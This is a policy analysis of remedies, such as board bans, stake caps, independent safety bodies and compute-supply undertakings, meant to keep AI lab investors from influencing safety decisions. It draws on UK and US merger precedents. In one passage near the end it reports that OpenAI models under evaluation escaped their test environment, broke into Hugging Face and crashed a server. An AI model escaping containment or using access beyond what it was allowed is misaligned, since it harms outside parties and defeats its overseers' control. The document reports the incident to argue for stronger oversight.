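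Another of the CMA's objections also applies to safety decisions. Nvidia had promised licensees early access to Arm's technology, but the CMA doubted that this would stop Nvidia from steering Arm's research towards its own needs. Research involves many rounds of discussion, and Nvidia could influence Arm's internal decisions in any of them. A lab also decides gradually what to test and how much risk to accept, often in meetings about something else. The investor's engineers may therefore have influenced a safety decision for weeks before anyone writes it down.

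The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021), a summary of its report to ministers, says that no behavioural remedy of any form would have been good enough in the first phase of review, when the CMA accepts only clear-cut remedies that leave no material doubt about whether they will work. The government ordered a second, longer investigation in November 2021 (UK government, *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation*, 2021). Nvidia abandoned the deal the following February, after the FTC sued to block it, so the CMA never decided whether a better version of the remedy might have worked.

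A lab with a minority investor has more reason to report a leak than Arm would have had. Nvidia would have owned Arm and employed its staff, so they would have had little reason to report one. Anthropic is separate from Google and Amazon, and its managers want to keep its secrets from investors that sell competing models. The CMA's concern about undetected breaches therefore applies less here, although a lab that depends on its investor for chips might hesitate to complain.

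The CMA has since become somewhat more open to behavioural remedies, but it still rejects those it finds uncertain. The law firm Ashurst notes a change in the "mood music", but describes how the CMA rejected the behavioural half of a remedy in a merger involving the logistics company Wincanton. Akin Gump's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when the CMA sent the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock to a second-phase investigation, it said the companies had proposed their behavioural remedies too late for it to assess them in detail. An investor and a lab that wanted to offer a firewall would therefore have to bring a detailed draft early in the review.

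### Board seats and shared directors

A ban on appointing directors removes the investor's vote on the lab's board and its automatic right to see board papers. It is among the easiest remedies to check, because companies normally publish the names of their directors.

The ban would do little if the investor could still choose who else joined the board. During Altman's return to OpenAI, Microsoft's executives gave their opinions on several candidates who did not work for Microsoft. An authority could forbid the investor to nominate, approve or veto any director, and forbid the lab to ask for the investor's opinion on candidates. The second rule would be hard to enforce because the people involved know each other well.

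The ban should also cover any other body that chooses directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, so an investor with an ally among the trustees could gain more influence than it would from a single director. When the CMA asked about this in 2024, Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had worked at Google.

In the US, Section 8 of the Clayton Act already forbids a person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. US agencies also apply it when a company puts different people on the two boards to act on its behalf. An agency does not have to prove that anyone misused information or that competition suffered. However, the usual consequence is only that one of the directors has to resign.

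The section has exceptions for companies that compete only a little. One applies if the competing sales of either company are below 2% of that company's total sales. Amazon's sales were $638 billion in 2024, so the exception would have applied that year unless its sales in competition with a lab reached almost $13 billion. The section might therefore not prevent an Amazon executive from joining Anthropic's board, even though Amazon develops its own AI models. A merger remedy could impose the ban regardless of how much the companies compete.

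In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement on section 8 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk had complained about Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards until he left OpenAI's in March 2023, and about the observer Microsoft later placed on OpenAI's board. The agencies took no position on the facts, but argued that a company should not be able to avoid section 8 by sending an observer in place of a director, since an observer can get the same sensitive information. They also argued that a claim does not automatically lapse when the person steps down, because the company could appoint someone else later.

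That second argument would matter for labs, since Microsoft gave up its observer seat voluntarily and made no binding promise not to take one again. But the statement is only the agencies' reading of the law. Section 8 mentions directors and officers, not observers, and a court could decide that it doesn't cover observers. An authority that wanted to keep observers off a lab's board would do better to write the ban into a merger remedy than to rely on this argument.

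### Observers and consultation rights

The papers a lab gives a board observer might include the launch timetable, a summary of safety tests, the lab's cash position, and the state of its talks with other chip suppliers. An investor that also supplies the lab's chips could learn from them how badly the lab needs its next delivery, and so how much a delay would hurt.

Board observers can influence a lab's decisions without a vote. Depending on the agreement, they may speak in meetings and ask for more analysis before a decision. They can phone directors afterwards, or tell their own company to prepare for a delay. Unlike directors, who have a legal duty to act in the lab's interests, observers normally owe it little more than confidentiality. Some directors may be reluctant to discuss doubts about a model in front of an executive from the company that supplies the lab's chips.

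An authority could ban the investor's board observers or make them leave when the board makes safety decisions. Making them leave is the weaker option, because an observer who is sent out when the board discusses the next model can guess that something is wrong with it. A ban prevents this, but the investor can still get information through calls between the two chief executives. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, it continued to have regular meetings with OpenAI and receive information from it.

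Consultation rights may be more useful to an investor than an observer seat, since they let it talk directly to the lab's managers. The CMA redacted the examples of what Google may discuss with Anthropic's management from the public version of its 2024 decision, so it is unclear whether they include safety decisions.

The CMA gave this right little weight on its own, partly because other investors had similar ones. It also considered whether Anthropic might defer to Google's expertise in AI, but noted that Amazon had considerable expertise too, and that most of the other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge. It found no indication in the internal documents that Anthropic gave Google's opinions particular weight or that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy. None of the supply and funding contracts required Google's consent to a course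 of action.

This is fairly good evidence that Google was not steering Anthropic in 2024, but weaker evidence of what Google could do now. Anthropic's computing commitments to Google are now far larger, and a manager might listen more carefully to advice from such an important supplier. In August 2024, during the CMA's inquiries, the parties also signed a new version of the side letter that contains the right, and they could change it again without asking the CMA.

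An authority with jurisdiction could delete the right or exclude safety decisions from it. It could also let the investor advise in writing, with a copy to the lab's safety staff. Written advice has some appeal because the investor might know something useful about a model's risks, and an executive may hesitate to put commercial pressure in a letter that a regulator could read. But this arrangement would only cover advice given under the contract, so Google's executives could still say the same things in a meeting about chips.

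### Keeping the shares without the power

Removing an investor's votes would change nothing at Anthropic, where Google and Amazon have none. It would have some effect at OpenAI, where Microsoft has votes as well as a large stake. An authority could make Microsoft give up its votes or pass them to an independent trustee. The authority would have to deal with vetoes separately, because an investor without ordinary votes may still have a contractual right to block a merger or a new share issue. The investor could then demand a concession on a launch in return for its consent.

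The closest precedent involves Hulu, a video-streaming service owned mostly by three media groups. When Comcast, the largest US cable company, took control of NBCUniversal in 2011, it acquired NBCUniversal's roughly 32% stake in Hulu. The Justice Department feared that Comcast would use its place on Hulu's board to hold back a service that competed with cable television. Under a consent decree, Comcast kept the shares but gave up its voting and governance rights in Hulu. The decree also required NBCUniversal to keep supplying Hulu with programmes, so it covered Comcast's role as a supplier as well as an owner.

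In 2013 Hulu's other main owners, Disney and Fox, tried to sell the service and then decided to keep it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that US officials were examining whether Comcast had improperly influenced that decision. According to the report, Comcast had told its partners that it would help make Hulu the cable industry's national streaming service if they kept it. The Justice Department never brought a case over this, and Disney and Fox may have had good reasons of their own to keep Hulu.

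If the report was right, Comcast did not need a vote or a board seat to influence Hulu. It controlled access to millions of cable customers, so it could offer Hulu's owners something valuable, and the decree did not limit that power. A cloud provider could make a similar offer to a lab, such as extra chips if the launch goes ahead in October. A broadly written ban on participating in the lab's governance might cover this, but the provider would describe the offer as an ordinary commercial proposal.

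US courts had faced a similar choice much earlier, over du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors. After the Supreme Court found a violation in 1957, a lower court let du Pont keep the shares but transferred most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. Those shareholders still gained whenever General Motors bought du Pont's paint. In 1961 the Supreme Court, by four votes to three, ordered du Pont to sell the shares instead, calling a sale "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure".

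### Capping or selling the stake

The fullest comparison between voting limits and a sale comes from British television. In November 2006 BSkyB, the main UK pay-television company, paid £940 million for 17.9% of ITV, the largest commercial broadcaster. The purchase hindered a takeover of ITV by the cable company NTL, which wanted to compete more strongly with BSkyB.

In 2007 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that BSkyB's 17.9% stake in ITV gave it material influence over the company. Some ways of raising money require a UK company to pass a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. BSkyB could therefore block a special resolution alone if turnout was below 71.6%, and turnout at ITV's meetings was low enough to make this likely. BSkyB could use that power to restrict ITV's plans and weaken it as a competitor.

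The commission considered letting BSkyB keep all its ITV shares but limiting how it voted them. It decided that this would not be effective enough and that BSkyB should cut its stake to below 7.5%. At that level, BSkyB could block a special resolution on its own only if turnout fell below 30%. The commission saw no need for a complete sale, which would have cost BSkyB more without protecting ITV much better. BSkyB also had to stay off ITV's board and could not buy the shares back.

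Voting limits would have left BSkyB with some power over ITV's future. A bidder for a UK company can normally force the remaining shareholders to sell once it has 90% of the shares it bid for, so an owner of 17.9% can prevent a complete takeover by refusing to sell, whatever it has promised about voting. A large investor in a lab would have the same power if the lab needed a buyer or wanted to reorganise its shares.

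The government imposed the remedy in January 2008, but BSkyB challenged it in two courts and did not sell the shares until February 2010, more than three years after buying them. By then ITV's share price had collapsed, and BSkyB lost about £350 million on the shares it sold. A frontier lab might release several generations of models in three years, so an authority would have to restrict the investor's influence during any appeal.

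The 7.5% limit cannot simply be copied for a lab either. It made sense because BSkyB's power came from votes. Google has no votes in Anthropic, so cutting its stake from 13.4% to 7.5% would remove very little formal power. The cut would make Anthropic less dependent on Google for future funding only if other investors would provide the money.

A cap on the stake could at least stop an investor's role from growing. Google and Amazon have agreed to caps in their contracts with Anthropic, but companies can usually change or waive such terms. An undertaking would stop them from doing so without the authority's consent. The cap would have to count loans and notes that convert into shares, since an investor can finance a lab for years before taking the shares. It might also have to count chips supplied on credit. A strict cap is risky because a lab that runs out of money may need its largest investor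 to rescue it.

In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. That November, the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. The department argued that Google could use its investments to control the products most likely to replace its search engine. The case concerned monopolisation, not a merger, and the proposal had nothing to do with model safety.

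Anthropic itself objected, telling the court that a forced sale would harm its ability to compete because a large block of shares would come onto the market at once and Google could no longer fund the company. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. It said evidence from AI companies had shown a risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. When the judge decided on remedies that September, he left Google's stake in Anthropic unchanged.

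Anthropic may have been right in its objection about money, since most of Google's investment came later. But a lab that depends on an investor also has reason to defend that investor, so an authority that wants to protect the lab cannot easily tell which motive for objecting is stronger. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so Google could sell its stake gradually to ordinary investors. However, the stake is probably worth more than $100 billion, and even a gradual sale could lower the share price while Anthropic was trying to raise money for chips.

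A complete sale ends any rights that come with the shares and removes the investor's reason to favour this lab over others. If the consultation right is in a separate letter, it would have to be ended separately. But Google would keep the chip contract, its strongest means of punishing a delay, and would no longer share Anthropic's losses if a release went wrong.

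## Reserving safety decisions to an independent body inside the lab

An investor that has sold its shares can still threaten to withhold chips, and it will usually direct that threat at the people responsible for the lab's revenue. A governance carve-out transfers certain decisions from an owner or investor to someone else. In a lab, a small body with no sales targets could decide whether a model is safe enough to train, test or release. Its members would still care whether the lab got its chips, but they would not lose a bonus by delaying a launch.

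### How to build a governance carve-out

The order first has to list the reserved decisions. A list of specific events is easier to apply than "all safety decisions", which would leave managers and the body arguing over which decisions are about safety. The list might include training a model above a stated size, testing it for dangerous abilities, giving it to anyone outside the lab, releasing it, and relaxing its safeguards. The body would review each of these events, whatever reason managers gave for going ahead. Managers should stay free to withdraw a dangerous model immediately without asking the body.

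The order then has to name the body. A committee of the lab's board gets information quickly, but its members also have to worry about the lab's finances. A separate trust or company has fewer divided loyalties, but managers can more easily withhold information from it.

How the body's members are appointed matters as much as what powers they have. If the investor cannot choose members but the chief executive can, the investor only has to persuade the chief executive. The existing members could choose their successors instead, subject to the authority's approval. If members serve a single fixed term, they don't have to please anyone to get reappointed. The lab should be able to remove a member only for listed reasons, such as incapacity or serious misconduct, and only after telling the authority.

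A committee that meets four times a year and reads summaries written by managers will mostly approve what managers want. To decide independently, the committee needs its own technical staff, direct access to models and test results, and a budget fixed for several years. It also needs computing power to run its own tests, and if the investor provides the lab's chips, the supply contract should set aside that capacity. Staff who report problems to the committee need protection, since most will go on working for the managers they have reported.

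Finally, the order has to state what happens in a deadlock. Suppose one member of a five-member body is ill and the other four split evenly. If a model launches unless a majority objects, an investor that wants an early launch needs only a tie. If a majority has to approve each launch, an investor with a competing model can delay the lab's model with a tie. A compromise would be to hold the model for 30 days and then let an outside expert, chosen in advance, decide.

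### The Times and The Sunday Times

The closest tested comparison is editorial independence, because UK merger law has tried for decades to keep newsrooms' judgment free of their owners.

Rupert Murdoch's company News International bought The Times and The Sunday Times in January 1981, when newspaper mergers needed a minister's consent. The papers were in financial trouble, and the minister consented without asking the competition authority for a report. The culture department's *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State* later summarised the conditions of that consent. Each editor controlled the paper's political opinions, gave journalists their instructions, and hired and dismissed them. The company had to have six independent national directors, and a majority of them had to approve an editor's appointment or dismissal. The directors also settled disputes between an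 editor and the owner, and Lord Haskel told the House of Lords that their decision was "final and binding" (Hansard, 1998).

On paper, the conditions included a list of reserved decisions, a body to protect them, and rules for dismissal and deadlock. Murdoch appointed Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times for 14 years, as editor of The Times, but by March 1982 Evans was no longer editor.

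Murdoch could not dismiss Evans without the directors' approval, so he announced that Evans had resigned. Evans insisted for several days that he was still the editor, then left with a pay-off of about $450,000, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*. Murdoch's aides said Evans had divided the staff and overspent. His supporters replied that he had repeatedly asked for his budget and never got a figure. His friends thought the real reason for his departure was that the paper did not support Margaret Thatcher. His severance agreement reportedly kept him from discussing it.

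The independent directors got a vote on Evans's successor, but not on his removal. London Review of Books' *Cross Words* quotes an account in which the company's chairman asked Evans to resign, chose Evans's deputy to replace him, and then asked the directors to approve the choice. Astor (1982), in *Owners and Editors*, wondered why Evans had not appealed to the directors, whose job was to arbitrate such disputes. Evans and Murdoch never agreed on what had happened. Murdoch told a public inquiry in 2012 that he had not tried to influence the paper's editorial line, and Ponsford (2012), in *Sir Harold Evans*, reports that Evans flatly contradicted Murdoch's account of his exit.

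Whichever of them was right, the conditions protected an editor against dismissal but did little for one whose owner wanted him to resign. The head of a lab's safety body could be pushed to resign in the same way. An order could require any member who leaves early to give the authority a written explanation, and could forbid severance terms that prevent this.

Budgets were another weak point. Andrew Neil edited The Sunday Times under the same conditions from 1983 to 1994. In 1994 the paper published articles alleging corruption in the Malaysian government, which threatened Murdoch's plans for satellite television there. Murdoch told Neil to stop, and Neil resigned soon afterwards. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications that if he had stayed, Murdoch would not have fired him right away, but that he would have faced "money drying up, budgets not appearing" (*First Report*).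 Neil was describing what he expected, since he left before it could happen.

The conditions lasted until 2022. When the company asked in 2019 to share journalists between the two papers, the government found that the existing terms "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities", according to DCMS's *Notice of Acceptance on the Proposed Undertakings* (2019). It accepted new undertakings that allowed the sharing and strengthened the arrangements for the independent directors. Less than two years later, the company asked to be fully released from the undertakings.

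The CMA advised that keeping the two papers separate was expensive, but the independence rules made up only a small part of their costs. Ofcom, the media regulator, thought a release would give the owner more opportunity to interfere, but considered harm to the public interest unlikely, partly because readers had many other sources of news. Both editors supported the release, and the independent directors told DCMS that the undertakings were no longer relevant. Nobody responded to the final consultation, and the UK government (2022) released the company from them in February.

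The independent directors then left. Press Gazette reported that the company had proposed a committee of at least three people, not required by law, to monitor independence and mediate disputes. An authority could make a similar outcome less likely by putting a lab's carve-out in a separate undertaking, so that ending a more expensive obligation would not also end the carve-out.

### Sky News in 2011 and 2018

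In 2010 Murdoch's News Corporation, which owned 39% of the broadcaster BSkyB, tried to buy the rest. To meet concerns about its power over the news, it offered to move Sky News into a new company in which it would have only a minority stake and most directors would be independent. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Clinton-Davis* (2011) records a minister's claim that the plan gave Sky News more independence than the original terms had given The Times.

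The plan also had a quorum rule under which the board could not hold a valid meeting about editorial matters unless an independent director with senior editorial or journalistic experience was present, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Beecham* (2011). A lab could use a similar rule to stop its board from approving a model without a safety expert present. But a vacancy would then block every such decision, so the order would also have to set a deadline for filling the seat. Lord Beecham asked whether the company could later rewrite its articles of association, the document that contained these protections. News Corporation gave up the bid in July 2011, during the scandal over phone hacking at one of its newspapers, so the plan was never tested.

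Murdoch's 21st Century Fox made a second attempt, and a minister referred it to the CMA in September 2017. Fox had first offered an editorial board with an independent majority and five years of funding for Sky News. Ofcom thought the offer would help but could be stronger, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The UK government later listed the four options the CMA had considered: a firewall, a ring fence, a sale of Sky News, and a ban on the deal.

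Under the firewall, Sky News would stay inside Sky, and a three-person Sky News Board would protect its editorial independence. The CMA found that this board would have no duty to look for breaches. The board could reject Fox's candidate for head of Sky News, but Fox would run the search and could propose someone else. Fox's board would also choose the Sky News Board's later members. The Sky News Board could apparently do nothing if Fox pressed the head of Sky News to resign, and Evans had been pressed to resign in roughly this way 36 years earlier.

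The CMA thought that better drafting could fix some of these faults, by letting the board run the appointment itself, investigate on its own initiative and have more staff. Other faults came from the relationship between the companies. Sky News staff would have to talk to Sky and Fox about budgets, technology and marketing, and any of those conversations could include a hint about coverage. The CMA saw no clear line between attempting to influence the news and doing ordinary business. It also doubted that staff would report their own employer, and noted that the authorities could punish a breach only after it had happened.

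The ring fence was much stronger. Sky News would become a separate company, still owned by Fox. The new company's directors would serve for no more than six years and could not return. An editorial committee with an independent chair would have the sole right to appoint, remove and pay the head of Sky News. The committee could hire outside advisers, and would have to send the authorities a record of any attempted interference the head reported. The company could not change the committee's powers without official approval. If Fox and the new company disagreed about later funding, each would submit a figure to an arbitrator, who would choose one of the two.

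The CMA rejected this too. Sky News was losing money and could not raise funds itself, so it would have to ask Fox for anything beyond the agreed budget. The CMA thought the arbitration clause only highlighted how much power Fox would keep, and that moving Sky News into an independent trust would not help because the trust would also need Fox's money. Ed Miliband, a former Labour leader, had argued in a submission that the ring fence was worse than the 2011 plan because Fox would own all of Sky News rather than a minority stake.

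The CMA concluded that only blocking the merger or selling Sky News would work, and it recommended a sale to Disney or another suitable buyer (Monckton Chambers, *Secretary of State announces decision and publishes CMA final report*). The minister agreed in June 2018. 21st Century Fox then offered undertakings that included a board of five to seven independent directors for Sky News, but only until the sale. Comcast outbid Fox for Sky that September, so the sale to Disney never took place.

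In a newer case, RedBird IMI, a venture funded mostly from Abu Dhabi, tried to take over The Telegraph in 2023 and said that its Abu Dhabi backer would be a passive investor. The government announced in March 2024 that it would ban foreign states from owning British newspapers, and RedBird IMI abandoned the purchase the next month. Foreign state ownership raised separate objections, but ministers again restricted who could own a news business instead of relying on promises about how the owner would behave.

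### How a lab differs from a newsroom

An authority cannot rely on outsiders to notice that a lab's safety body has stopped working. A newsroom publishes every day, so its readers, rivals and former staff can notice if it stops criticising the owner's friends. But a lab makes a few large decisions in private, and if it cuts a month of testing under pressure, the public sees only a new model and may never learn that anyone wanted to wait.

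A lab's safety decisions would also be easier to monitor than a news organisation's editorial decisions because there are fewer of them. The CMA could not imagine monitoring every conversation that might affect a news story. A lab releases perhaps a dozen important models a year, and its safety body could record the evidence, the vote and any contact with the investor for each one. This record would not cover the small choices engineers make earlier about what to test.

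A lab with several investors and billions in revenue depends much less on any one investor than Sky News would have depended on Fox. But its safety body depends on the lab for all its money. The CMA's doubts about the ring fence therefore apply more to the lab's managers, who may pass on an investor's pressure, than to the investor.

A newspaper's mistakes are also easier to tolerate, because readers can turn to another paper if an independent editor misjudges a story. If an independent safety body wrongly approves a model, the model may harm people who have never used it. The main reason to protect an editor's independence is to preserve a variety of voices, whereas a safety body has to be competent as well as independent.

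### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation and got about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, but both agreed not to in return for commitments. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) said it wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come before the company's financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms.

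The main protection is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve its actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any other material they get on safety. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

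On safety and security issues, the company's own directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore cannot properly vote for an early launch on the grounds that Microsoft would earn more, but could still argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission.

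The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other shares that carry a vote on directors, so an investor cannot buy its way onto the board without that approval. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a better deadlock rule than Fox's arbitration because the overseeing body settles the dispute.

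California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the nonprofit's special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Members of a nonprofit board committee are to be available to meet state officials twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

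A right to notice is weaker than a right of approval, however. Fox's ring fence would have needed official consent for any change to the editorial committee's powers, while OpenAI only has to notify California beforehand. The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's board replace the committee's members, and most of that board also runs the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a campaign group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the company.

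These commitments bind OpenAI and came from charity law. The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charitable assets, and OpenAI's nonprofit held some of the most valuable in the world. They would have no similar leverage over a lab that no charity controls, such as Anthropic, which set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust voluntarily. Microsoft did not sign the memorandum, so it remained free to bargain harder over computing if the committee delayed a model. A merger authority could bind the investor as well as the lab, but it would first have to establish jurisdiction and harm, which the attorneys general did not have to do.

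### What has happened since

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It relied on public sources, so OpenAI may have done more to comply than the coalition could see.

| Commitment | What was publicly known |
|---|---|
| Committee can delay or halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for a delay |
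| Contract giving the committee an approval right | OpenAI had not published it |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Second director serving only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | None named; two new directors had joined both boards |
| Majority of independent directors at the company | Altman was the only executive, but several directors had business ties to OpenAI |

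Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted when it used its powers. This is the best available evidence that a reserved safety body can work inside a frontier lab. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and outsiders cannot tell whether the delays cost OpenAI or its investors anything without knowing when and why they happened. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has strong authority, or it may mean that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

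A harder case for the committee came that summer. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had traced suspicious behaviour by the models to these tests by June 27 but saw no need to halt them. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company later said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

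The models did this damage before OpenAI had released them, so a body that reviewed only releases would have had no chance to stop it. A carve-out has to cover dangerous tests too, and require staff to report serious incidents to the body within hours. The committee's remit includes model development, but its members are part-time directors who would have needed their own staff to follow an evaluation day to day. There is no sign that investor pressure played a part.

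OpenAI's leaders may also disagree with the attorneys general about the nonprofit's job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may not have meant to dismiss its oversight role.

### If the committee is captured or wrong

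A protected body can make bad decisions, and the protection makes them harder to correct. Its members may come to share the views of the managers they see every week, or hope for a job with the investor later. The independent directors of The Times agreed that their own role was out of date, and an outsider could not easily tell whether they were right about the newspaper market or had come to see things as the owner did. The CMA thought that a permanent board could gradually lose its independence, which is a good argument for limiting members to a single term and barring them from working for the investor for some years afterwards.

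Independent experts can also be wrong in good faith. They might hold back a useful model over a risk that turns out to be tiny, or approve one whose danger their tests missed. A competition authority is badly placed to correct them because it knows less about AI than they do. It could check that the body had enough evidence, staff and time to decide, without reviewing the decision itself.

If the body can stop a release but cannot order one, an investor that wants faster releases gains less by capturing it, because managers could still refuse to launch. But the body's approval might make a risky launch look safer than it is, particularly if managers exaggerate the approval, as Altman reportedly did with the GPT-4 approvals from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board. The body should therefore send its decisions in writing to every director.

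An investor with a competing model could instead use a captured body to keep the lab's model off the market. To limit this, each hold could expire after 90 days unless the body renewed it with written reasons that the authority could read. An investor that wants an early launch might then try to wait out the hold, so the body should be free to renew it as often as the evidence supports.

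## Undertakings on computing supply, launch timing and licences

Limits on voting rights would not make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it still has to buy computing power from some of them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

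About four-fifths of Anthropic's computing costs go towards future models. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. An investor could therefore slow the next model without interrupting service to customers, and few outsiders would notice.

Managers who fear for their next chip delivery may give way to the investor without being asked, so a supply undertaking has to make them confident in advance that delaying a launch won't reduce their chip supply.

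A lab with several computing suppliers is less vulnerable to losing one. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller lab for this reason, but distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that is powered and online. When every supplier is short of electricity, a lab that loses one cannot easily switch to another.

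### Capacity, price and notice

The first undertaking would turn the promises in the supply contract into a duty that an authority can enforce:

> The investor shall deliver the computing capacity in the schedule, on the dates and at the prices listed there, whatever the lab decides about training, testing or releasing a model.

Under the contract alone, only the lab can complain about a late delivery, and it may not want to sue a supplier it depends on.

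The schedule should name the generation of chip, the speed of the network connecting the chips, and the share of time they must be working. Labs and cloud providers often announce their deals in gigawatts, which measure electrical power, but an old chip does much less computing than a new one with the same power. An investor could therefore deliver every promised gigawatt and still set the lab back. The lab could run the same test job every month, and a drop in speed would show that the chips or the network had got worse.

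Slow delivery is harder to prove, because data centres are often late for innocent reasons. The best evidence would be a comparison with deliveries to the investor's own AI teams. If their chips arrived two weeks late on average and the lab's arrived eleven weeks late, the investor would have to explain the difference. But a lab may take only a few large deliveries a year, so averages will seldom be conclusive, and someone would have to read the records of who decided which customer got which data centre.

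Late delivery also costs the investor money. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays its minimum commitments only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. That loss is a weak deterrent when chips are scarce, since the investor can rent the same chips to someone else or use them for its own models. A rule for shortages would help by guaranteeing the lab at least as large a share of its order as the investor's own AI teams get of theirs.

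Fixing prices for ten years could hurt the lab, because the cost of a given amount of computing usually falls. The undertaking could set the listed price as a maximum and let the lab ask for any lower price the investor gives a comparable customer. But an investor that has to pass on every discount will offer fewer of them.

The investor can most easily pressure the lab at renewal, when it can ask for tougher terms without breaking any promise. The lab's managers will expect this, so a guarantee that ends in 2030 gives them much less confidence in 2029. If the lab had an option to extend on the same terms, that would postpone the problem. An arbitrator could also set the terms if the two sides disagree, using the investor's recent offers to other large customers as evidence.

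The second undertaking covers an outright cut:

> The investor shall not end or reduce supply without giving the lab enough written notice to move the work elsewhere, and shall keep supplying on unchanged terms until the notice expires.

Switching to another computing supplier can take well over a year, as it apparently did for OpenAI. An investor could try to avoid the notice period by reducing supply without a formal cut, for instance by letting small contracts lapse or moving the lab's computing to a less reliable site. The order should therefore define a cut by its result, such as any month in which the lab gets less than 90% of its scheduled capacity. The monthly usage records would then be enough to identify a cut.

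A notice rule for investors would not stop other suppliers from withdrawing. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, and his AI company sells the rival model Grok. A remedy attached to Amazon's investment could not bind SpaceX, so the supplier meant to replace Amazon might be less dependable than Amazon.

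### Punishment for a safety decision

An investor can deliver every chip on time and still punish the lab through its funding, its fees or the attention its sales staff give to the lab's products. A broader undertaking would cover these:

> The investor shall not treat the lab less favourably in supply, funding, distribution or technical support because the lab has made a safety decision or might make one.

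It is hard to prove that an investor treated a lab worse because of a safety decision, since the investor can usually point to a commercial reason. US whistleblower law deals with a similar problem by shifting the burden of proof. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who reported fraud has to show that the report contributed to their dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. An order could apply the same rule to any worse treatment in the twelve months after a safety decision, and could require the investor to rely on records made before the lab announced the decision.

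A lab could abuse this protection against retaliation by announcing a safety delay shortly before a hard negotiation and then calling every tough offer retaliation. The protection should therefore apply only to decisions that the lab's safety body has recorded with reasons, and the investor should be able to show that its offer matched the terms it was asking of other customers.

A lab can be penalised for a safety delay without any decision by the investor. Amazon has tied up to $20 billion of further investment in Anthropic to commercial milestones, much like Google's revenue targets. If a delay makes Anthropic miss a target, the contract automatically reduces its funding, without any retaliation by Amazon or Google. The order would need a separate sentence extending any such deadline by the length of the safety delay. The investor could respond by setting later targets that only a lab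 with no delays could meet. Comparing those targets with the lab's own forecasts from the same month would show this.

The minimum payments create a similar pressure, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice. Suspending the payments during a delay would relieve the pressure on the lab but would be expensive for the investor. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, so a three-month suspension would postpone nearly $3 billion in payments for data centres Amazon had already built. A suspension would also be hard to justify while the lab was still using the chips for research and testing. Letting the lab sublet idle capacity would cost the investor much less. The investor might refuse every proposed tenant, but a list of refusals with reasons would reveal this.

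### Freedom to buy elsewhere

The best protection against a supplier is usually a second supplier, so the order should keep that option open:

> The investor shall not prevent the lab from buying or building computing capacity elsewhere, or charge it more for doing so.

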